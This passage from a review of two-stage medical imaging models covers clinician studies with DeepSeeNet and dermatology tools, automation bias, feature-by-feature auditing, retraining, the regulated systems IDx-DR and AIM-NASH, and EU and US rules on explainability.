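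Researchers have since proposed several policies for choosing which feature scores to correct. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) cites three such papers from 2024 and 2025, including one about inaccurate experts. The order of corrections can matter a great deal. In Tarek and colleagues' brain tumour model, making corrections in a random order made the grades worse.

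### What dermatologists did with the scores

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let experts correct the scores themselves. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can look similar. The model displayed its diagnosis and its scores for 22 clinical features, such as "plaque" and "scale". Each score had a slider, and moving it updated the diagnosis. The model correctly diagnosed about 70% of the photographs in the study.

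Furby and colleagues report that seven of the 12 clinicians moved a slider, making 93 changes across 32 of the 120 readings. They class 48 of these changes as corrections of an error and the other 45 as experiments to see how the model would respond. Only 14 of the 93 changed the model's diagnosis.

The corrected feature scores were mostly at least as accurate as the model's own, but the model's diagnosis mostly did not improve, contrary to what the knee simulation would suggest. Furby and colleagues think the model weighted the features differently than the doctors would have. A doctor can correct a feature that the learned second stage hardly uses without changing the diagnosis.

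Furby and colleagues also report signs of misplaced trust. When doctors left the sliders alone, their diagnosis matched the model's 82% of the time, more often than the model was right. When they moved a slider, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis only 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that moving the sliders helped doctors trust the model about as much as they should. But people tend to move a slider when they already disagree with the model, so the disagreement may have caused the changes rather than resulted from them. Doctors who made no changes were also about as accurate as the others (78.0% against 78.6%).

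With only 120 readings, the study could have missed any effect that wasn't very large. It also had no group that saw the diagnosis without the features, so it can't show what the features added. A companion study, in which 104 people played blackjack, did include such a group. Showing people the features (the card totals the model had read) raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Letting people change the features brought no reliable further gain.

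### Twenty-four clinicians with DeepSeeNet

The largest test of a two-stage model on the AREDS scale is Chen and colleagues' study in *JAMA Network Open* (July 2025). They recruited 13 retina specialists and 11 other ophthalmologists from 12 institutions to grade photographs of the 240 patients on whom they had tested DeepSeeNet by itself. In each round, a clinician graded one batch of patients unaided and another with DeepSeeNet's help, and the order switched from round to round. After two rounds, each clinician had graded all 240 patients once, half of them with help. A month later, the researchers shuffled and renamed the patients, and the clinicians graded them again, this time with help on the other half. This let the researchers compare each clinician's aided and unaided grades for the same patients.

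| What the clinicians graded | Mean F1 unaided | Mean F1 with DeepSeeNet | Clinicians who improved (of 24) | Assisted clinicians who did worse than the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 37.71 | 45.52 | 23 | 19 |
| Drusen size | 59.83 | 66.22 | 23 | 17 |
| Pigmentary abnormality | 68.11 | 75.00 | 23 | 19 |
| Late AMD | 56.98 | 61.26 | 16 | 6 at most |

The clinicians' gain in the overall grade was large, and all but one improved. That clinician lost a quarter of a point. The biggest improvement was at a score of 3, where F1 rose from 23.09 to 34.36. The gain on late AMD could be due to chance.

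The last column shows that the model alone graded patients better than 19 of the 24 clinicians who had its help. On late AMD, though, 18 of the 24 clinicians beat the model, as the earlier comparison with specialists would predict. Clinicians who overrode the model on drusen and pigment were wrong more often than right, but on late AMD their judgment was better than the model's. The clinicians could see which features lay behind each grade, but they had no way of knowing when to defer to the model. Chen and colleagues instead blame the difficulty of making such software explainable and trustworthy.

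A clinician using the model might do best by accepting its drusen and pigment scores and judging late AMD herself. A two-stage model allows this because it reports the feature scores as well as the overall grade. Chen and colleagues didn't test this approach.

The study does not show that the features caused the gain. It compared clinicians with and without help, and no group saw the overall grade without the features. DeepSeeNet's F1 on these patients was about 48, so a clinician who ignored the features and always copied its grade would have raised their F1 from 38 to about 48, above the assisted average. An equally accurate end-to-end model that gave only the overall grade might have helped as much.

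The model's help saved less time after the first round. In that round, it cut the grading time per patient by 10.3 seconds, from an estimated 39.8 seconds unaided. For the later rounds, the published paper gives a saving of 6.9 to 8.6 seconds, but the preprint, *Towards Accountable AI in Eye Disease Diagnosis* (Chen, Keenan and colleagues, 2024), gives 1.7 to 3.3 seconds. The two versions roughly agree if the published figures are how much the saving shrank after the first round, since 10.3 − 8.6 is 1.7 and 10.3 − 6.9 is 3.4. The lasting saving is then probably two or three seconds per patient, or one to two minutes for a clinic of forty.

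Unaided clinicians had sped up by 12 to 14 seconds by then, so everyone was grading a patient in well under half a minute, or about four seconds for each of the six readings. The preprint also warns that using patients from DeepSeeNet's own test set may overstate the model's accuracy. Clinicians would have had more errors to catch on the patients from Singapore, where the model did worse.

### A design that separates the features from the grade

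A study needs at least four groups to find out what the features contribute, and Bogani and colleagues ran such a study in 2026. The first group worked unaided, the second saw only the model's answer, the third saw the answer and the features, and the fourth could also change the features and see the answer update. In one experiment, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Neither experiment tested clinicians classifying medical images.

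Each person judged ten items, each with six features. The model was right about eight items and wrong about two, so that everyone saw some errors. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct, and the five most accurate people in each group won a small bonus.

| Group | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and features | 83% | 82% |
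| Answer and features that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the gain came from the answer alone. Copying it every time would have scored 80%, about the same as the second group. The features added another two to four points, a difference that could be due to chance. For the sparrows, however, only the two groups with features did reliably better than people without support.

Features did help when the model was wrong, which is the case that matters most to the transparency argument. When the model misjudged an email, 68% of the people who saw its features still judged the email correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw only its answer. A wrong feature, or a set of features that didn't fit the answer, seems to have made some of them doubt it. The sparrow experiment showed no reliable difference.

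About a third of the people who could change the features never did so (36% with the emails and 35% with the sparrows). The others were more likely to change a wrong feature than a right one. With the sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrong features and 5% of the right ones, and with the emails 22% and 9%. But if a model gets 10 of 100 features wrong, people changing features at the sparrow rates would correct about three of the ten and introduce errors in four or five of the other 90. At the email rates, they would correct two and introduce eight errors. Changes at the sparrow rates improve the feature list only if more than about 13% of the features were wrong. Some of the changes were probably experiments that people undid, so the actual harm to the feature list may be smaller, but the better a model's features are, the more selective its users have to be for their changes to help.

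People classified the sparrows more accurately when they changed features (88% correct) than when they didn't (79%), but this was not true for the emails. Without the people who never changed anything, the fourth group scored 86% on the sparrows, just reliably above the 79% of the group that saw only the answer. Because this comparison excludes passive people from only one group, the difference may partly reflect motivation. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation can't fully explain it, since the same exclusion did not improve the email scores. That is a fair reply, though effort may have helped less with the emails.

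The researchers conclude that features help when the task is hard for the user, the features are easy to see, and the user takes part. The sparrow task was close to the best case because they had checked by hand that every feature was visible in every photograph. Pathologists often disagree about comedonecrosis and compressed glands in prostate tissue, so judging those features would be more like the email task, where people had to decide whether a message had an "operational tone".

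A medical version would randomly assign ophthalmologists to the same four conditions on the same photographs, and would report accuracy separately for patients the model graded correctly and those it graded incorrectly. Detecting a difference between 80% and 83% accuracy takes roughly 2,600 gradings per group by the usual statistical standards, and more in practice, because gradings by the same clinician tend to be similar. Furby and colleagues had 120 gradings in all, but Chen and colleagues collected 5,760 in each of their two conditions, so a study of the required size is feasible with a few dozen clinicians.

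### Melanoma with and without the features

Dermatologists have come closest to such a test. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, compared an ordinary diagnostic model with one that also named the features behind its diagnosis and marked their locations. Dermatologists trusted the second model more and were more confident in their diagnoses when using it. Higher confidence is useful only when the diagnosis is right, so the next study examined accuracy and where the doctors looked.

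In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 magnified photographs of melanomas and ordinary moles, first with only the model's diagnosis and then with the features as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

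This is direct evidence from specialists comparing a bare diagnosis with a diagnosis plus features, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the specialists always saw the features second, and a dermatologist may do better just from looking at a difficult mole again. A group that saw the bare diagnosis twice would have shown how large that effect is. Random assignment, as in the email and sparrow experiments, avoids the problem.

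Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists' eyes stopped more often on complex lesions and on lesions where they disagreed with the model. The researchers take this as a sign of mental effort. It suggests that disagreement made the dermatologists look harder, but it doesn't show that looking harder led them to the right answer.

### When the features make a wrong answer more convincing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Feature scores should reduce it, because they give the clinician something to check. They can also increase it, because a wrong diagnosis looks better supported when it comes with a list of plausible findings.

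*Proto-Caps* describes a small test in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules on CT scans with three kinds of help: the model's estimate of malignancy alone, the estimate with scores for the nodule's features, or both with example images for each feature. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own criteria and were useful as guidance.

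Whether this kind of explanation helps or harms overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that adding the features raises clinicians' accuracy from 90% to 94% when the model is right, and lowers it from 40% to 30% when it is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, clinicians' average accuracy rises by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 percentage points. If it is right 60% of the time, their accuracy falls by 1.6 points. The break-even point in this example is about 71%, and DeepSeeNet graded 67% of patients correctly in its original test. The features could therefore help in a hospital's trial but hurt later if a change of camera made the model less accurate.

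*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) tested wrong suggestions on a larger scale, with mammograms. The explanations were simulated. A senior radiologist drew coloured maps of suspicious areas, and a set of numbers showed how much each clinical attribute had contributed to the suggestion. Radiologists had to click to see the maps, and the software recorded each click. Ud Din and colleagues report in their 2026 review that 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and that neither the maps alone nor the maps with the attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

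In the email experiment, by contrast, features helped people resist a wrong answer. Both kinds of result may be right. Someone reading an email can see whether it asks for a reply, but it is harder to judge whether a nodule has a slightly irregular edge, and a score on the screen can sway that judgment. If this explains the difference, features protect against errors mainly where clinicians could have judged the feature without help, and wrong scores are most persuasive for the features on which experts disagree most.

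Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only six tested safety directly, for instance by deliberately including cases that the model got wrong. Two found that explanations improved safety, two found that they reduced it, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found reduced safety, ten clinicians went along with the software in 86% of the cases it had misclassified, whatever form the explanation took. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing from breast images became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. Almost none of the explanations in these studies were feature scores, so the findings apply more to explanations in general than to two-stage models.

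Both positive studies changed the way doctors received advice. In one, 16 doctors saw similar past cases instead of a highlighted image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten doctors saw the evidence for a diagnosis next to the evidence against it. Both arrangements make the doctor compare before deciding. A two-stage model could be used in the same way if the ophthalmologist entered her own six readings first and then saw only the model's scores that differed from hers.

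*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review that isn't limited to images, reports that clinicians do substantially worse when the software gives them wrong advice, and that they often can't tell wrong advice from right. More experienced clinicians trusted the software less than junior ones did, which makes sense because juniors have more to gain from it. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in poor ones, but not always.

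### Approval is easier to measure than accuracy

Many studies collect clinicians' opinions of an explanation, which takes less work than testing how they use it. Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, showed 15 pathologists in Augsburg five kinds of saliency map for a model that assigns Gleason patterns to prostate tissue. The pathologists completed 44 evaluations of ten slides. They rated the Grad-CAM++ maps highest, and most found both the grades and the maps helpful.

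The researchers chose slides that the model had graded mostly correctly, and they didn't measure whether the maps changed anyone's grade. A pathologist's opinion of a map on an easy slide is weak evidence of what she would do on a slide where the model had mistaken pattern 4 for pattern 3. The study also didn't include named features such as cribriform glands, so it doesn't show whether pathologists would prefer those to coloured areas.

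Three studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison between saliency maps and explanations based on clinical findings. Ud Din and colleagues report that ten radiologists rated saliency maps poorly because the maps often marked the wrong place, and a companion study found that such maps did not improve lesion detection. In the third study, seven radiologists used an interactive system that explained its output in terms of clinical findings, and their understanding, trust and scoring accuracy improved. The studies differ in design, and none has more than ten readers.

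Clinicians also like clinical features when they use them in practice. In a test of ultrasound software for pregnancy scans at six hospitals, 46 clinicians found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful about three-quarters of the time. But clinicians can like an explanation without benefiting from it. When 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans, a model's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a saliency map raised it only to 88.5%. Of the decisions they changed because of the map, 31% were wrong. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received a model's reading of chest x-rays with saliency maps during real shifts in 2020 and didn't change their diagnoses.

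In the sparrow and email experiments, overall trust was about the same whether or not people saw the feature scores. People who changed features were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. They had found mistakes in it, and some doubt was reasonable because the model was wrong about two items in ten. If a questionnaire is scored so that higher trust means success, this reasonable doubt counts as a failure.

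Clinicians may also misjudge how well they follow an explanation. In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of output from explainable software and often overestimated how much they had understood. To find out whether its ophthalmologists check drusen scores, a hospital would learn more by slipping in a few photographs with scores it knows are wrong, and counting how many they correct, than by asking them.

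## Auditing a system in use, feature by feature

An ophthalmologist can check a drusen score against the photograph, but some errors are too rare or too slight to notice one patient at a time. An auditor looks for these errors by reviewing hundreds of patients together. For example, a model might wrongly report pigment changes in 2 eyes out of 100 one month and in 6 out of 100 the next. The ophthalmologist would see a few extra mistakes and correct some of them, but would have to count them to notice that the error rate had tripled.

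A hospital, a manufacturer and a regulator can each do part of this work. The hospital has the photographs, knows when it bought a new camera, and can ask its own specialists to regrade a sample. The manufacturer can retrain the model and compare hospitals that share their data. The regulator mostly sees documents and trial results before the product goes on sale. Auditing by feature requires stored feature scores, so a hospital that saves only the overall grade loses most of the evidence.

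### Tracing DeepSeeNet's false alarms

DeepSeeNet gave some patients a score of 5, meaning late AMD, when they didn't have it. Peng and colleagues re-examined the photographs to find out why. Half of these patients had noncentral geographic atrophy, which has not reached the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. In a quarter, a digital artefact covered the fovea. The model also tended to mistake a pale retina for atrophy.

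The group probably contained eight patients, four with noncentral atrophy and two with artefacts. The published specificity implies 11 false alarms among the 849 eyes without late AMD, and the half with atrophy and the quarter with artefacts must both be whole numbers of patients.

The two causes need different remedies. In the patients with atrophy, the network had probably detected real damage that the trial's definition of late AMD left out. The 2024 revision of the scale counts that damage as late disease, so the network's grades would be correct under the newer definition. The patients whose images had artefacts need a new photograph, and more training images of late AMD wouldn't help much.

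An auditor with only the grades would have found the eight wrong scores of 5 and traced them to the late AMD network, because only a late AMD reading can produce a 5 on this scale. With the feature scores, she would also have known which eye's photograph to check first. The causes were found by looking at the photographs, which she could also do with an end-to-end model. For this group of errors, scoring the features separately did little more than reduce the searching.

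Auditing by feature helps more with scores from 0 to 4, where most of DeepSeeNet's errors were one step off. If the model gives a patient a 3 instead of a 2, the mistake could be in the drusen or the pigment reading of either eye. DeepSeeNet graded 148 of the 450 test patients wrongly, and an auditor with each patient's six readings could sort those errors by feature in an afternoon. She could also find wrong readings behind grades that happened to be right, which an audit of grades alone would miss.

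### A monthly audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A clinic photographs both eyes of 1,000 patients a month and grades them with a model like DeepSeeNet. In May it replaces its camera, and the model starts misclassifying a random 10% of eyes with small or no drusen as having medium drusen. Nothing else changes, including the mix of patients.

| What the auditor counts | April, old camera | May, new camera |
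|---|---|---|
| Patients with score 0 | 43.0% | 41.9% |
| Score 1 | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Score 2 | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| Score 3 | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| Score 4 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Score 5 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Eyes read as medium drusen | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Eyes read as large drusen | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Eyes read as having pigment changes | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The model misreads 100 eyes in May, but only 14 patients get a wrong score, because medium drusen in only one eye add no points. Four of the 14 are among the clinic's 400 patients with small drusen or none in both eyes, and the model misreads both of their eyes. The other 10 are among the 100 patients with medium drusen in one eye and small or none in the other, and the model misreads the second eye.

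With 1,000 patients, a share of around 43% varies by about three points from month to month by chance, so nobody would investigate a fall of 1.1 points. The share of eyes with medium drusen normally varies by about two points, so a jump of five stands out.

If the fault got worse and the model misread 30% of those eyes, 66 patients would get a wrong score instead of 14. The auditor can therefore use the feature's rate to notice the fault while the harm is still small, and to decide where to look. If specialists regraded 100 patients chosen at random in May, she would expect them to find one or two wrong scores. If they checked 100 eyes that the model had read as medium, she would expect about 20 mistakes.

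She still needs to look at photographs, because either a bad camera or a real change in the patients could change the rate. A clinic that still has an old camera in another room can compare the two. Splitting the results by age, sex or ethnic group may also show that a feature score works less well for some patients. Wu and colleagues cite a hip-fracture program whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 after researchers matched the patients on personal and hospital factors.

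Rare features are the hardest to monitor this way. Of the 1,000 patients, 40 have late AMD. If the model began to miss 10 of them, the count would drop to 30, but a count of 40 can easily vary by 12 through chance. Because late AMD matters most, the clinic would have to pool several months of data or have a specialist reread a sample of the photographs in which the model did not find it.

The specialists' grading can drift as well. At the Wisconsin reading centre, every grader regraded the same set of photographs each year, without seeing the earlier grades. A clinic could do the same with its own fixed set to check whether its specialists had become stricter. The model's answers on that set should never change unless someone has changed the software, so the set would also catch an unannounced update. It can't catch a camera fault, because the photographs are old.

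### Retraining, and auditing again

A model that does badly on new patients usually needs more training, and then it needs another audit. Chen and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeeNet further on AREDS2 photographs and called the new version DeepSeeNet+. They had 39,916 photographs from 2,940 participants and used 70% for training. The table gives average F1 for the overall score.

| Test patients | DeepSeeNet | DeepSeeNet+ |
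|---|---|---|
| 240 from the original AREDS test set | 0.476 | 0.479 |
| 150 from AREDS2, scores 3 to 5 | 0.516 | 0.640 |
| 180 from a population study in Singapore | 0.390 | 0.524 |

The article's text gives 0.650 for AREDS2, but its table gives 0.640. The Singapore study is the best test of the three because neither version trained on its photographs.

The preprint by Chen and colleagues gives the Singapore gain as 13% in the abstract and 29% in the results. The score rose from 39.0 to 52.4, so the 13% should read "13 points". As a proportion of the starting score, the gain is 13.4 / 39.0, or about 34%. The 29% matches neither calculation and may be left over from an earlier draft. The published article gives only the two scores.

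F1 also fell at some scores, which the average does not show. Among Singapore patients, F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.71 at a score of 4 but fell from 0.26 to 0.19 at a score of 2. On the original AREDS patients, the average barely moved, while F1 at a score of 3 fell from 0.44 to 0.34. With about 30 to 40 patients at each score, some of these changes are noise.

The article's table breaks the results down by overall score, not by feature, so a reader can't tell whether the Singapore gain came from the drusen, pigment or late AMD network. A hospital deciding whether to switch would have to make the feature-by-feature comparison itself. DeepSeeNet's design makes that comparison easy, and the code is public.

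### An audit without a case to check

Wu and colleagues use "auditable" in a narrower sense for their 2026 CT system, ACT. The system uses phrases from radiology reports, each of which a text program has already turned into a list of 5,120 numbers. ACT multiplies each phrase's list by how well the phrase matches the scan, then adds the lists together and rescales the total to get a single list of 5,120 numbers for the scan. It predicts each of 221 diagnoses from a weighted sum of those numbers, using separate weights for each diagnosis.

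The audit applies those weights to the phrases instead of to a scan:

alignment of a phrase with a diagnosis = sum of (diagnosis weight × phrase number), over all 5,120 numbers

The researchers subtract the average phrase, then average the result over 20 training runs. The phrase with the highest alignment points most strongly towards the diagnosis.

For bronchiectasis (widened airways) and pneumonia, the top-ranked phrases were the ones a radiologist would expect. For other diagnoses they often weren't. Only 97 different phrases ranked first across the 221 diagnoses. A phrase about widened bile ducts ranked first for 15 of them, including ventilator dependence. For cancer that has spread, the top phrases described drains, stents and earlier surgery, which are signs of treatment rather than of the disease itself. Wu and colleagues suggest that the unexpected phrases stand in for age, acute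 illness and previous care.

To try to fix the problem, they wrote rules for 86 diagnoses that kept only relevant phrases, rebuilt the scan's numbers from those phrases and retrained the weights. The typical diagnosis kept 1,744 phrases, less than half a percent of the total. The average AUC rose from 0.741 with every phrase to 0.751, but AUC fell for 31 of the 86 diagnoses.

So the shortcuts weren't needed for accuracy, at least for these diagnoses. It is less clear whether the restriction removed them. Every match score comes from the same summary of the whole scan, so the match for "pleural effusion" could still carry some information about the patient's age. Checking this would take the kind of leakage test described earlier, but Wu and colleagues report only accuracy after the restriction.

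The alignment also doesn't measure how well the phrase matches any particular scan. A radiologist can't use it to learn whether calcified arteries raised one patient's score for depression, or even whether that patient's arteries are calcified. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is global and doesn't show that a confounder affected any individual. With DeepSeeNet, the radiologist could also check a single patient.

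### Two systems that regulators have reviewed

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens people with diabetes for retinopathy in primary care. In 2018 it became the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image. AIM-NASH scores liver biopsies in drug trials. Its maker, PathAI, renamed it after the disease was renamed, according to MLO's *PathAI's AIM-MASH AI Assist achieves FDA qualification for MASH clinical trials* (2025).

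| | IDx-DR (LumineticsCore) | AIM-NASH (AIM-MASH AI Assist) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Refer to an eye specialist, or retest in 12 months. No result if the photographs are poor | Scores for fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring, with the areas marked on the slide |
| Who checks each case | Nobody has to | A pathologist accepts or rejects every score |
| What the main validation study measured | Sensitivity and specificity of the overall result | Agreement with expert readers on each feature |
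| Permitted equipment | One camera, the Topcon NW400 | One scanner, the Aperio AT2 |

IDx-DR looks for disease features but doesn't show them to American clinics. According to the FDA's review summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the software can analyse the features that matter to a retina specialist. Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* also describes decisions based on the same signs that specialists use. In Germany, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, the output is a level (none, mild, moderate or severe), which is still an overall grade.

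The people who took the photographs in the FDA trial had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. They could not have judged whether a red dot was a microaneurysm, so a list of lesions would not have helped them check a case, but it could help an auditor. At present a clinic can count how many patients the system refers and how many photographs it can't read. The eye specialist who sees the referred patients can count the false alarms, but patients who are told to come back in a year may see no specialist in the meantime. In the trial, the system missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease.

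The FDA judged the system on results like that one. Of 900 participants at 10 primary care sites, 819 had usable results, and readers in Wisconsin graded their eyes on the ETDRS scale from separate photographs. Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* gives 87.2% and 90.7%, with the sensitivity corrected for the deliberate recruitment of patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The company also filed a protocol specifying how large a software change would require a new submission to the FDA.

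AIM-NASH is the better example of features in use. One set of networks marks fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scar tissue on the slide, and another turns the marks into a score for each feature. The first three scores add up to the activity score for fatty liver disease. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) compares the software with individual pathologists on each feature, using a panel's consensus as the reference. The software did better on inflammation and swollen cells, the features on which pathologists disagree most, and was no worse on fat and scarring. The agency also reviewed a separate test of the marked areas.

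That December, the FDA (2025) qualified the tool for use in trials, based on evidence that pathologists using it agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. Under the qualification, the pathologist remains fully responsible for the final reading.

In the workflow that the European agency accepted, the pathologist signs off a feature score if it is within one point of her own. If it differs by two points, she rejects it and the slide goes to a second pathologist. A one-point difference can still change whether a patient qualifies for a trial. Two of the trials that supplied biopsies for PathAI's development work admitted only patients with an activity score of at least 4. If a pathologist would score a biopsy 1 for each of the three features, a total of 3, and the software gives 2, 1 and 1, she accepts its scores because each is within one point of hers. The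 patient is then eligible with a total of 4, although she would have excluded the patient based on her own scores.

If the software scored fat one point too high across a whole trial, the error would matter a good deal, but pathologists might not reject any scores because a one-point difference is ordinary disagreement. To monitor for such errors, PathAI plans to collect cases from every score level, compare the software's scores with an expert consensus, track how often they are one or two points off, and investigate any large shift. It will collect extra cases at levels that were scarce in training, such as the absence of inflammation (57 of 6,227 images). The results go to the European agency with each drug application that relies on the tool.

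This is close to the invented clinic's monthly audit, and it is possible only because the tool reports each feature, but it is still a plan. The agency notes that pathologists have so far rejected a negligible number of scores. The software may be very good, or pathologists may tend to accept what is on the screen. The comparison with independent experts should show which is true. PathAI has locked the model, so a major change would probably require a new review.

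### What the law requires

In December 2026, neither EU nor US law requires an imaging system to report feature scores.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, which includes Class IIa devices such as IDx-DR. Article 13 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that users can interpret its output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, which includes knowing its limits, staying alert to automation bias and being able to override it. Feature scores would be a good way to meet both articles, but the Act doesn't prescribe a method. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A maker could argue that an end-to-end model with clear instructions and an honest account of its error rates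 also complies.

These duties didn't yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. Under the Act as adopted, they start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Until the duties apply, makers work under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires them to monitor their products after sale but doesn't require them to do so feature by feature.

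The US rules for retinal screening software date from the IDx-DR decision and are still in use. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* shows that the agency cleared another retinopathy screener, iPredict-DR, under the same regulation on 2 July 2026. The maker must describe the algorithm, test how much results vary with the operator and the camera, provide training, and warn users about poor images. The label must state what the device outputs and how well it performs. The rules do not require a doctor to review each result.

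In US law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 comes closest to requiring an explanation that can be checked. It exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the exemption gives makers of imaging systems no incentive to show the reasons for their systems' results.

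The retinal rules may even discourage makers from displaying lesion scores. A maker must report sensitivity and specificity for each endpoint the device reports, and the label must summarise performance for each output. If the FDA counted lesion scores as outputs, a screener that displayed microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates would need evidence for all three, while one that displays only "refer" needs evidence for one result. Patel, Parwani and Satturwar (2025) also point out in *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* that no regulator has issued a general threshold for sensitivity, specificity or agreement with pathologists.
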